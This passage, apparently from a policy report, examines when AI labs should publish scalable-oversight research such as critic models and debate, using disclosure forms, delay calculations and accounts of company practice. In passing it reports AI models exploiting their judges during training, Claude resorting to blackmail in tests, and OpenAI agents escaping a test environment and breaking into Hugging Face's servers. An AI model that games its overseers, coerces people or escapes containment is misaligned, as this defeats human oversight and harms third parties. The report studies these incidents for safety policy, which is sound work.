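Outsiders can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. A new committee then decides, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision. Conjecture gave outsiders a say only when it wanted to publish, so this is an improvement. However, someone who can read only the log will find it much easier to show that the review date has passed than that the committee's reasoning was weak.

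### The form applied to a critic model

Suppose a company has trained a critic that finds errors in code written by AI agents. The company's engineers catch 55% of deliberately planted errors on their own and 75% with the critic's help. The researchers also train two copies of a coding model. The copy trained with the company's usual judge solves 40% of new tasks, and the copy trained with the critic as the judge solves 46%. The committee might fill in the form as follows.

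1. *Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?* Rival developers could train on the critic's scores and release stronger models without checking them any better. The committee first has to decide whether ordinary commercial training counts as misuse. If it does, almost every good oversight method qualifies for restriction. If it doesn't, the form leaves out the main danger and covers only a smaller one, that someone practises against the critic until malicious code gets past it.
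2. *How plausible is the harm, and how large?* One member thinks the critic would save a rival two weeks, and another thinks three months. The company's tests can't settle this, because they measured a gain in scores and not in time.
3. *Could redaction, averaging or controlled access reduce the harm?* The company could leave out the training recipe and let a few outside teams test the critic. The committee has to guess whether a skilled reader could rebuild the recipe from the rest.
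4. *Which disclosure level applies?* The committee makes the engineers' results and a list of errors that the critic misses public. It redacts the training comparison and gives three outside teams controlled access to the critic.
5. *When will the committee reconsider?* It will do so in twelve months, or sooner if another group publishes a comparable critic. Someone has to watch for such a critic and decide what "comparable" means.

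The form has no line for the benefits of publication, or for how soon others would find the same method. It covers *C* in the earlier formula but not *S*, *E* or *r*. This makes some sense in a scheme that presumes openness, since the committee can take the benefits for granted. But the critic's benefits and harms come from the same model, and the committee can't weigh them against each other if it records only the harms. A company that adopts the form should add a line for each missing estimate.

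Navaie also leaves open whether all the members must agree. Suppose the critic is too dangerous to publish, and each of the three members has an independent 10% chance of thinking otherwise. If a restriction needs all three signatures, it fails about 27% of the time. If two are enough, it fails about 3% of the time. But requiring all three also makes it very unlikely that a harmless result will be restricted. The company should choose the voting rule before it knows which result the rule will apply to.

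The level of scrutiny depends on what the company claims. If it claims only that engineers caught more planted errors, the paper might count as routine research. If the company then relies on the critic to show that its next coding agent is safe to deploy, the same finding needs review by the standing body and the full set of checks. Someone has to notice this change in use, which may come long after the original committee has finished.

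The log can also reveal too much. If an entry shows that the company is withholding "reward-training results", rivals can infer that the critic probably works as a reward. A vaguer entry such as "additional experiments" avoids this but gives outsiders little to challenge. Navaie argues that a group can publish that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, without defeating the restriction. That argument is more convincing for a dangerous attack than for a training method, where rivals may learn a lot from knowing there is something worth hiding.

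No laboratory has to follow the proposed scheme. Navaie acknowledges that a company adopting it alone would pay for reviews and hostile replication while its competitors paid nothing, and suggests three ways to change this. Conferences could make compliance a condition of acceptance, funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute important claims, and regulators could build the requirements into existing rules. The first two would have little effect on a company that doesn't submit papers or need grants. A company that never mentions a result also avoids the log and the appeal. Navaie recommends testing the scheme with a laboratory, funder or conference before treating it as proven.

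### Publishing the warnings without the recipe

Partial release works best when the safety benefits and the capability gains come from different components. In the prover-verifier experiment, for example, a group could have described the readability training and withheld the details of the verifier. The hypothetical critic is harder to divide, because the ability that helps an engineer notice an error also helps the training algorithm penalise it. The company can't release only the part of the critic that improves safety, but it can choose which facts about the critic to publish.

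Known failures are usually the best candidates for release. Suppose a critic model often misses errors that depend on several files. Once this is published, any company that uses a similar critic can have people check those cases. Publication also helps capabilities somewhat, because a developer who knows about the weakness can fix it and get a better training signal, but the developer still has to build the fix. If products already rely on critics with the same weakness, the company that found it can warn their makers privately and publish once they have had time to respond, as security researchers do with software flaws.

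Publishing a test set of programs with planted errors would let any developer measure its own critic, but developers could also train on the answers. The company could instead give the test set to an outside evaluator that keeps the answers secret and returns only overall scores. Other developers would learn how good their critics are without receiving thousands of labelled examples.

Readers can learn something about a method's value for training from its test results. The earlier toy calculation used only two rates, how often a judge approves good answers and how often it approves bad ones. A company that publishes both rates to show that its critic helps human checkers has also shown how strong a training signal the critic gives. A competent reader can therefore tell that the critic is a promising reward even if the company leaves out the training comparison.

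A partial release can leave out how well the critic holds up when a model is trained against it, which is probably the most useful information to withhold. A critic can score well on ordinary work and still fail after thousands of training steps that reward a model for exploiting its mistakes. Rivals would want to know how long training can run before that happens and which changes delay it, and they would need many expensive experiments to find out themselves.

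Safety researchers also need some of the information that would be withheld. A company that trains on a critic's scores should know when the model starts to exploit them. One compromise is to publish what this failure looks like and how to detect it, but not the changes that let training continue longer. Outsiders could then use the warning, although they couldn't fully check the company's claims about its own training.

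The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a similar division for biology in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Its three-level scheme covers tests of whether AI systems could help someone cause biological harm. Some information goes to the public, some only to trusted experts, and some stays private. This suits biology because a company can often report that a model passed or failed a test without publishing the dangerous questions and answers. With an oversight method, rivals learn part of what they want to know just from hearing that it works.

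AI systems may also make redaction less effective. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It left the release of the 1,147-page document to a committee of five physicists, who first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. In November the physicists published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but withheld the document that explains it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar explanations from the code and publish them.

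A Lean proof contains every logical step, so the agents only had to explain an existing argument. A table of a critic's results contains much less, so anyone rebuilding the training recipe would still have to run experiments. But Kim and Lee needed only a suggestion in the original prover-verifier paper to build their version, and AI agents can do a growing share of that work. A company could test its redactions by giving the edited paper to a capable agent, or to engineers who have never seen the method, and asking them to reproduce the part it removed.

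### Sharing with a few

Controlled access avoids the problem of reconstruction by giving a few people the whole result, so it depends on who they are and what they promise. In spring 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a version for interpretability research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. People from different organisations would form a network, commit not to use their findings to advance capabilities, and share freely with one another.

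Soares presented this as a response to a trade-off he couldn't resolve. He guessed that interpretability researchers were not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if the work succeeded well enough to matter, researchers would find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and would need to start working in private before they found them. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

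His promise is harder to apply to scalable oversight. An interpretability researcher can study a model without making it stronger, but an oversight researcher who improves a judge often means to train with it, and that training may be what makes the model safer. If members promise never to use the judge as a reward, they lose part of its safety benefit. If they promise to use it only to make models safer and not more capable, the promise is hard to keep, because one training run can't easily improve safety without also improving capability.

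A workable promise would have to name the permitted uses. Members might agree to use the critic to help human reviewers and to test finished models, but not to train general-purpose models with it until they had shown that their reviewers could still check the results. Other members could at least ask to see that evidence. The group would still have trouble detecting a breach, because outsiders rarely see what a company does during training. An employee who learned the method through the network might also take it to a company that never joined, much as researchers carried RLHF between companies.

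One commenter suggested that such a network would need non-disclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, standard security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet, and admitted that these would slow the research. Another objected that people who picture research as producing one big theoretical insight underestimate how much secrecy would hinder it. They said much interpretability research produces tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. This commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

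The argument about tools applies strongly to critics. A small network could tell the company whether its main claim holds, but it would probably miss errors that appear only in unusual programming languages or in code from industries that no member works in. Many ordinary users would find those errors sooner.

A third commenter worried that if cautious researchers hold back and others don't, the fastest developers will increasingly be those who share freely and expect AI to turn out safe without special effort. This concern applies mainly to a network whose members slow their own work. A network that gives careful developers better supervision without slowing them could have the opposite effect.

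A trusted intermediary could hold the critic and run it on other developers' work, so that they learn about errors without receiving the model. This would allow some sharing without relying on many people's promises. However, a developer can also train on the error reports. Limiting the number of requests would help with a small customer, but a limit high enough for a large company's ordinary reviews might also be high enough for a training run.

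An intermediary might be more useful for finding out whether another group has the same result. Two groups could each give it a confidential, dated description. If the descriptions matched, it could tell both groups so without showing either one the other's description. Each would then have evidence about replaceability, and they could decide together whether to publish, which would also reduce the unilateralist's curse. They would learn less if there was no match, since a rival might have the method and not have registered it. The intermediary would also need enough expertise to recognise the same idea in different words, and the unpublished results it held would be a target for theft.

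Giving selected people early access also raises the question of who selects them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI released its October 2026 results in three ways. It published the mathematics directly, published the computer science while an outside group prepared explanations, and left the release of the physics to experts it had chosen. An advisory panel on mathematics that OpenAI created recommended against choosing individuals for priority access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's concerns as unequal access, biased selection and "borrowed reputation", meaning that respected names can make a result seem credible when nobody else has seen it.

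The same could happen with an oversight result. If a company invites three friendly academics to test its critic and then announces that independent experts have approved it, readers can't tell how thoroughly the academics tested it. The company would have a stronger case if someone else chose the testers, if the testers could publish criticism without its permission, and if it disclosed what they weren't allowed to see.

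### What companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum runs a formal system for sharing information between rival AI companies. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published in March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information:

- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards
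- threats to the models, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum described its information-sharing agreement as "narrowly scoped" and restricted it to members. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three of the agreement's categories while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other leading AI companies and to produce resources too sensitive for public release.

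Under these categories, a member that discovered how to get malicious code past AI reviewers could probably warn the others. The agreement doesn't list training or oversight methods, so members have no clear way to share the critic itself under it. It also gives academics and small groups no access.

The omission makes commercial sense. When one company tells another about a jailbreak, the second can protect its users and the first loses very little. When it shares a better critic, it may help a competitor train a better product. The Forum's legal arrangements also may not transfer easily, because competition authorities might treat rivals who share security warnings differently from rivals who agree not to use certain training methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (May 2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections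 for information sharing, and noted that companies can voluntarily brief governments on preliminary findings.

Companies have found it easier to share test results. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported on tests of each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Two companies could do something similar with critics, each running its critic on a small sample of the other's work and reporting the errors it found. Both would learn what their own judges missed, and the small sample would be of limited use for training.

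### What a delay buys

A delay keeps a result from rivals only until one of them finds it or someone else publishes it. Suppose a group plans to wait *D* months, and other researchers would take *m* months on average to publish the same result. If their chance of publishing it is the same every month, the expected time before the result becomes public is *m*(1 − e^(−*D*/*m*)).

| Planned delay | Expected delay if others take 6 months on average | Expected delay if others take 24 months on average |
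|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 9.4 months |
| 24 months | 5.9 months | 15.2 months |

If others are about six months behind, extending the delay from one year to two adds only about three weeks of protection. But outsiders may wait the whole extra year to examine the group's code and data. The group can avoid most of this extra wait by promising to publish as soon as a comparable method appears. The table counts only public rediscoveries, but the protection also ends, unnoticed, when a rival finds the method and keeps it secret.

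A fixed embargo, such as the one Google DeepMind reportedly applies to some papers, is easy to administer, but the right length depends on *m*, which nobody knows in advance. The best evidence about *m* would come from oversight methods that one company kept secret and others later published.

OpenAI's "universal verifier" may be such a case. Shortly before GPT-5's release in August 2025, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, and especially on a universal verifier that automatically rated the quality of a model's output. Press accounts described one language model checking and grading another's answers using outside sources, and linked the technique to OpenAI's gold-medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. They gave little detail about how the verifier worked. OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-5 system card that it trains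 its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which fits the reports but doesn't establish that a universal verifier produced the gains.

Comparable ideas were already public. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a July 2025 paper from the data company Scale AI and collaborators, described how to train models on questions in medicine and science that have no single checkable answer. A language model scores each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the score becomes the reward. In November DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved as many of the Olympiad problems as OpenAI's model, and explained how it had trained the verifier.

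OpenAI announced its Olympiad result a little over four months before DeepSeek published its method, so the general approach was available to any competent developer within months. Any lead OpenAI kept after that must have come from details, scale or a better version of the approach. The gap between the two dates doesn't measure how long secrecy delayed competitors, because OpenAI may have had its verifier long before July and the two methods may differ in important ways. DeepSeek's verifier also judges only mathematical proofs, which is much narrower than "universal".

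If the reports were accurate, they also show that a secret can lose much of its value without outsiders getting anything they can check. Rivals learned that a leading company considered automatic judges worth a large investment, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Safety researchers still had no information about how often the verifier was wrong or how the models exploited it.

Two companies can also publish the same result almost at once. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models found their proofs on 16 October. OpenAI published on 26 October, and Anthropic followed within hours. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis,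 said that the coincidence shocked him. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), both companies published independent proofs of another conjecture in the theory of computation on 23 November.

If OpenAI had decided on 16 October to keep its refutation secret for a year, it could not have kept the knowledge from Anthropic, its main competitor, for even a day. It might still have kept the refutation from the public, since Anthropic published only after OpenAI had and might otherwise have waited longer. Two companies with the same secret can each assume that no one else has it and keep accepting the drawbacks of secrecy without gaining any advantage over each other.

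These cases probably exaggerate how quickly rivals would find an oversight method. The hypothesis was a famous, precisely stated problem, and a computer could check the answer. A company building a critic has to choose its own goal, collect data and run long experiments, and it may not recognise a good method. People also notice simultaneous discoveries more than cases in which one company stays ahead for years. On the other hand, every leading developer wants a better training signal for tasks that people struggle to check, and they have similar AI systems helping with the search. A group should have specific evidence before assuming it is two years ahead.

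### When the secret can end

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies planned to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

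They had been more open about some other findings of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The companies withheld more when disclosure could have exposed systems that people still depended on.

The joint statement follows parts of Navaie's scheme. The companies announced that the findings existed, gave a reason for restricting them and shared them with a government that could act on them. They did not set a date for reviewing the restriction or name the people responsible for it. They also rejected the idea that everyone should stop looking for such weaknesses, arguing that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography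 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but the companies appeared to be continuing it.

The secrecy gives users time to move to standards that don't share the weakness. They have to move because nobody can repair the mathematics, whereas a software company can repair a flaw before researchers describe it. Once nearly all users have moved, publication will do much less harm and the secrecy can end. Some harm will remain, because anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the change could still try to read them.

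An oversight method has no equivalent of that repair. If the company keeps its critic secret for a year, other developers will be just as able to use it to train their models at the end, and probably more so, because they will have stronger models and more computing power. Delay helps only if something else improves in the meantime, such as the tools for supervising the models that the critic would help to train.

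The company therefore has to choose an end point itself. It could publish when another group releases a comparable critic, or when a newer method makes its critic obsolete. Both events are fairly easy to observe, but by then publication will help safety researchers less. It would be more useful to wait until the developers most likely to adopt the critic can reliably check the stronger models it would produce. That condition addresses the actual danger, but the company can't easily tell whether its competitors meet it, and could always justify more delay by saying that they weren't ready.

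A restriction on an oversight result should expire unless someone renews it. To renew it, the committee would have to complete the form again with current evidence about rivals, safeguards and comparable methods. Otherwise, the material would become public on the expiry date. An outside body could hold a copy and release it even if the company had closed or its staff had moved on.

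## How AI companies decide, and how to tell safety reasons from commercial ones

Companies that build and sell AI models do much of the research on scalable oversight, and better ways to judge a model's output also help them build better products. A company that keeps an oversight result private may want to avoid speeding up careless rivals or to stay ahead of its competitors. Outsiders have to infer the reason from staff accounts, press reports and a few company statements.

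### What outsiders know about each company

Google DeepMind's restrictions are the best documented. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

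The accounts of seven insiders are good evidence that the rules exist and that staff see them as commercial. They are weaker evidence about oversight research, because it is unclear whether a paper on debate or AI critics counts as "strategic". A simple wish to beat a rival also doesn't explain why managers held back work on OpenAI's weaknesses, since publishing it would have embarrassed OpenAI. They may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

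The most direct evidence about oversight comes from the company's safety team, which described its research on "amplified oversight" (its name for scalable oversight) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Most of the effort was going into experiments on debate, and this work "has not been published yet". The team had published a theoretical design called prover-estimator debate, which deals with a dishonest debater who splits an easy problem into many hard parts to hide a flaw. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, not find the flaw. The dishonest debater must then identify a wrong estimate, but can't, because splitting the problem has hidden the answer from both debaters. The team had also published a study of people checking facts with AI help. Evidence gathered by the AI helped them a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and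 confidence could make them trust it too much.

The team released theory and a finding about human checkers, but its experiments on debate, which are probably closer to a usable training recipe, remained private. This pattern would appear whether the company was protecting a training signal or the experiments weren't finished. Shah and Farquhar gave no reason for the delay, though they wrote that the team now focuses more on getting its work into Google's products.

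In August 2026 Google announced that it was moving 90 people who assess its models' risks out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports that the group's head, Helen King, said external publication would remain important and the company would support it. Several team members feared losing independence and access to DeepMind's developers. The group tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so King's promise doesn't cover the oversight team.

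Accounts from former DeepMind staff may also be incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British researchers' contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company. Google told staff on 30 October 2026 that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It dropped the lifelong restriction for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but still expected it to silence colleagues.

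The evidence about Anthropic is more favourable but thinner. It comes mainly from *On closed-door AI safety research*, a long analysis posted on an online forum in 2025, whose author spoke to two unnamed staff members. In late 2023, one said that Anthropic had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. The author's impression was that Anthropic weighed each paper's benefits against dual-use risks and commercial losses, and leaned towards publishing. A senior researcher later said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams considered whether a paper was worth the effort.

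Both people were describing their own employer, and neither gave an example of a paper that Anthropic had held back. Anthropic's record offers some support for their account, since it published Constitutional AI, a clearly dual-use method for training a model on an AI judge's feedback, guided by written principles. But we can't tell from the published papers how many others the company kept internal.

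Current and former OpenAI staff have publicly disagreed about how freely the company publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm, and that most of this work was never published. Leo Gao, who worked there, replied that OpenAI had published most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, since they were describing different work. Steven Adler, who had left the company, recalled resistance on several projects to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao said he had met none, but acknowledged that he was unusually willing to ignore such pressure.

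An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI told the forum author that approval had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. An unnamed former member of the Superalignment team, which worked on supervising very capable systems until OpenAI disbanded it, said the team had mostly been free to publish. These people worked in different teams at different times, so OpenAI's practice probably varied. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* dates tighter limits at both OpenAI and DeepMind to about 2022, when the companies began turning their research into products.

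None of these accounts describes a written rule for publishing oversight results. The forum author proposes comparing how often companies publish safety papers with how often they publish other papers over time. That would be better than collecting impressions, but researchers would also need to know how much work each company had finished but not published.

### Motives for keeping safety research private

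Commercial withholding here means keeping a safety result private to protect a company's market position or reputation. The forum author calls this "safety hoarding." The table lists the motives the author suggests, each with an example of an oversight result that a company might keep private for that reason.

| Commercial motive | Oversight result it might keep private |
|---|---|
| Being known as the only safe company | A critic that makes the company's products noticeably more reliable |
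| Selling a more useful model | A way to stop a coding model from cheating on its tests |
| Having a head start if laws become stricter | A proven way to show regulators that people can check a model's work |
| Waiting until the public cares more about safety | A finished paper that would attract more attention next year |
| Denying rivals a capability gain | A recipe for training longer against a judge |
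| Avoiding criticism for not using an expensive safeguard | A method that makes answers easier to check but less accurate |
| Avoiding bad publicity | A finding that human reviewers miss many of a model's errors |

The motives in the last two rows are the easiest to tell apart from a concern about capabilities, because the results being withheld would give rivals little help in building stronger models. Bad publicity does harm companies. After Anthropic reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests, one reader complained that the press had punished the company for being open. Another thought the criticism was fair because, in their view, Anthropic had presented some of Claude's drastic behaviour as a feature. The author replied that Anthropic's own report had called such behaviour concerning.

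Another reader doubted that safety would attract many customers. A business cares whether its supplier's model makes mistakes, but it bears only a tiny share of any added risk to humanity, so it has little reason to pay to reduce that risk. This objection is good for research on distant dangers but much weaker for scalable oversight, because a critic that catches faulty code prevents the mistakes that customers notice.

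Companies often leave work unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend on the next model, and companies may set a high standard for papers to protect their reputations. Some work doesn't seem new enough to publish. A team might spend months adapting a known type of critic to its company's code and end up with a much better critic, but no idea that a conference would accept.

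The author also accepts that there are several legitimate reasons to withhold a paper. It might advance rivals' capabilities, explain how to defeat the safeguards on a deployed model, or cause alarm over a preliminary finding. It might also end up in the training data of future models, and a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems misbehaving may become more likely to misbehave itself. The researcher Alex Turner calls this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", but doesn't think people should stop sharing pessimistic opinions about AI because of it.

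The author was confident that leading companies keep some safety research private, but "much less confident" about why, and thought that innocent explanations probably account for most of it. The clearest evidence of commercial withholding comes from another industry. In an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people working on self-driving cars described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and worried that shared crash data would reveal how their companies built their machine learning systems. The commercial motive is probably weaker at AI companies, because most language model developers don't have to demonstrate safety before releasing a product, as self-driving car companies do.

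One commenter applied the argument to scalable oversight. The commenter thought this work makes up a large share of safety research at AI companies and is useful enough for capabilities that companies probably don't want to publish it by default. The author agreed that this was a hard case and had no good solution, beyond perhaps asking a trusted intermediary which details were safe to share.

### Why one decision can have two explanations

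Suppose two companies have each built the critic from the earlier disclosure example, which also works well as a judge when training models. Both expect that publishing their paper on it would help a rival train a stronger model, so both keep the paper private. One fears that careless rivals would train models they can't supervise, while the other fears losing customers to rivals. Both could truthfully say that the paper would advance other developers' capabilities.

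Safety and commercial motives can also exist in the same company. Its safety researchers may oppose publication because they worry about the pace of AI progress, while its managers oppose it because they worry about sales, and nobody then has to find out which reason was decisive. Its leaders may sincerely believe that their company is the most careful one and that protecting its lead protects everyone, so they could describe a commercial decision as a safety decision without realizing it.

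In the online discussion that included Gao and Adler, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company encourages safety work that also improves capabilities, and that colleagues were generally puzzled by the view that safety work should avoid this. If that attitude is typical, managers would seldom withhold an oversight paper because they thought AI was advancing too quickly. They might still withhold it to keep the improvement for their own models.

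Safety and commercial motives favour different decisions when a result affects safety and profit in opposite ways. If a company finds an inexpensive way to help people catch a model's errors, but the method is nearly useless for training, a company concerned with safety should publish it, while one concerned only with profit might keep it as a selling point. Conversely, a company might publish a powerful training method to impress investors or recruit researchers, although caution about capabilities would favour secrecy. Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from decisions like these than from the decision about the critic, provided that they find out about them.

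A company can make the right decision for commercial reasons or a bad one out of sincere concern for safety, so its motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do later. A company that withheld the critic for safety reasons should release it once other developers can supervise the stronger models they could train with it. A company protecting its market position would wait until the critic was no longer valuable.

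### Tests that outsiders could apply

One test of a company's safety reasons for withholding a training method is whether it uses the method itself. If it calls the method too dangerous to publish but uses it to build its next product, it is still adding to the capabilities it claims to worry about. This test can mislead, because a careful company may use the method to make its own model safer and withhold it because rivals would be less careful. Another company may leave a method unused simply because it costs too much. A more informative test is what changed after the company adopted the method. Its safety explanation is more believable if it also spent more time checking the stronger model than if it only released the model sooner. Outsiders would need internal records to tell the difference.

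Willingness to share the result with rivals' safety teams is another sign that a company is withholding it from publication for safety reasons, since those teams could use it to supervise their own models. But the method could soon reach the people who train the rival's products, so a company may also have sincere safety reasons for refusing to share. Sharing may also be commercial, if a few leading companies exchange methods and leave smaller competitors out. Exchanging test findings is a weaker sign because it gives away less. After exchanging model tests with Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI reported that Anthropic's findings largely matched its own research priorities. This confirmation was useful, but neither company had to hand over a training method to get it.

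A company that worries about helping rivals could still show its critic model to a government institute or to a nonprofit that sells no models. If it refuses, that worry is a less convincing explanation for withholding the critic, although the company might still distrust the outsider's security.

Outsiders can also ask whether the company wrote down its reason when it made the decision. Navaie's disclosure form would be such a record. A record written months later, after a journalist asks, is much weaker evidence. But employees soon learn which reasons get approved. If "could accelerate unsafe development" gets approved and "could help a competitor" doesn't, they will write the first even when they mean the second. The forum author suggests that outside auditors could read a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors could compare the recorded reasons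 with the results and with what managers wrote to one another at the time.

The condition a company sets for release says more about its reasons than a review date does. A review date suggests that the company means to publish eventually, but a commercial embargo can have an end date too, as DeepMind's reported six-month rule does. Waiting until the company's next model is on sale protects a product, while waiting until other developers can check the models the result would produce addresses a danger. Even in the second case, the company itself decides when its rivals have met the condition.

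Whether a company publishes unflattering results can also help distinguish safety reasons from commercial ones. Suppose it publishes results about its successful critics but withholds a finding that its reviewers miss a third of serious errors. The finding contains no training recipe, so concern about capabilities doesn't explain withholding it very well. The company could still have other good reasons, since describing a specific blind spot could help an attacker and an early finding could be wrong. A company could also publish a few minor embarrassments to look honest while keeping the serious ones private.

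Outsiders can compare how a company treats oversight research with how it treats other research. If it says it withheld an oversight paper to avoid speeding up AI but publishes a more powerful training method the same month, its explanation is inconsistent with its conduct. However, outsiders have to guess how much each paper would help rivals, and different committees may have made the two decisions without ever discussing a common standard.

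One test of a company's reasons for withholding results is whether it sets a risk-based condition for release. Suppose outsiders initially consider safety and commercial reasons equally likely, and that 60% of companies with safety reasons would set such a condition, compared with 40% of companies with commercial reasons. Seeing the condition then raises the chance that the reasons concern safety from 50% to 60%. If a company passes four independent tests of this strength, the chance rises to about 84%.

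In practice, the four tests wouldn't be independent, because one public relations department could arrange for the company to pass them all. Passing all four might then be little better evidence of safety reasons than passing one. Companies would also adapt once they knew the tests. If those with commercial reasons learned to pass as often as those with safety reasons, the results wouldn't help distinguish between them.

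Outsiders should therefore give most weight to actions that a company motivated by profit would be reluctant to take. For example, a company could release the critic on the agreed date while it still had an advantage, or decline to train its next product with the critic until reviewers could check the results. Filling in a form is weaker evidence because a company can do it while giving up almost nothing.

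### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examine its internal records of the incident. About a week before 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the incident.

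OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that the company's investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

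The researchers rejected this explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given no details. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

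The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote in an open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's main recommendations, including continued dialogue between its safety researchers and others in the field. It did not publish the details of its investigation, so outsiders can't determine whose account is right.

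Whatever the truth, the dispute gives employees a reason to be careful about informal conversations. The former Superalignment researcher had told the forum author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Such sharing depends on staff knowing roughly what they may discuss. If they think they could be fired for a misjudged conversation, they may stop talking to outsiders even about results their company would let them share.

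The dismissals provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI withholds oversight methods. The public accounts concern an incident investigation, an email inbox and efforts to keep models' written reasoning readable. Neither side described an oversight paper that OpenAI had blocked or that the researchers had disclosed.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Another dispute was over the outside evaluators AI companies had promised to let in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. They feared that evaluators working inside one company would take trade secrets to another.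 One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators work.

The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports, but removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose major cuts. Reuters' sources also said the talks were changing quickly, with Anthropic apparently softening its position between 5 and 8 October.

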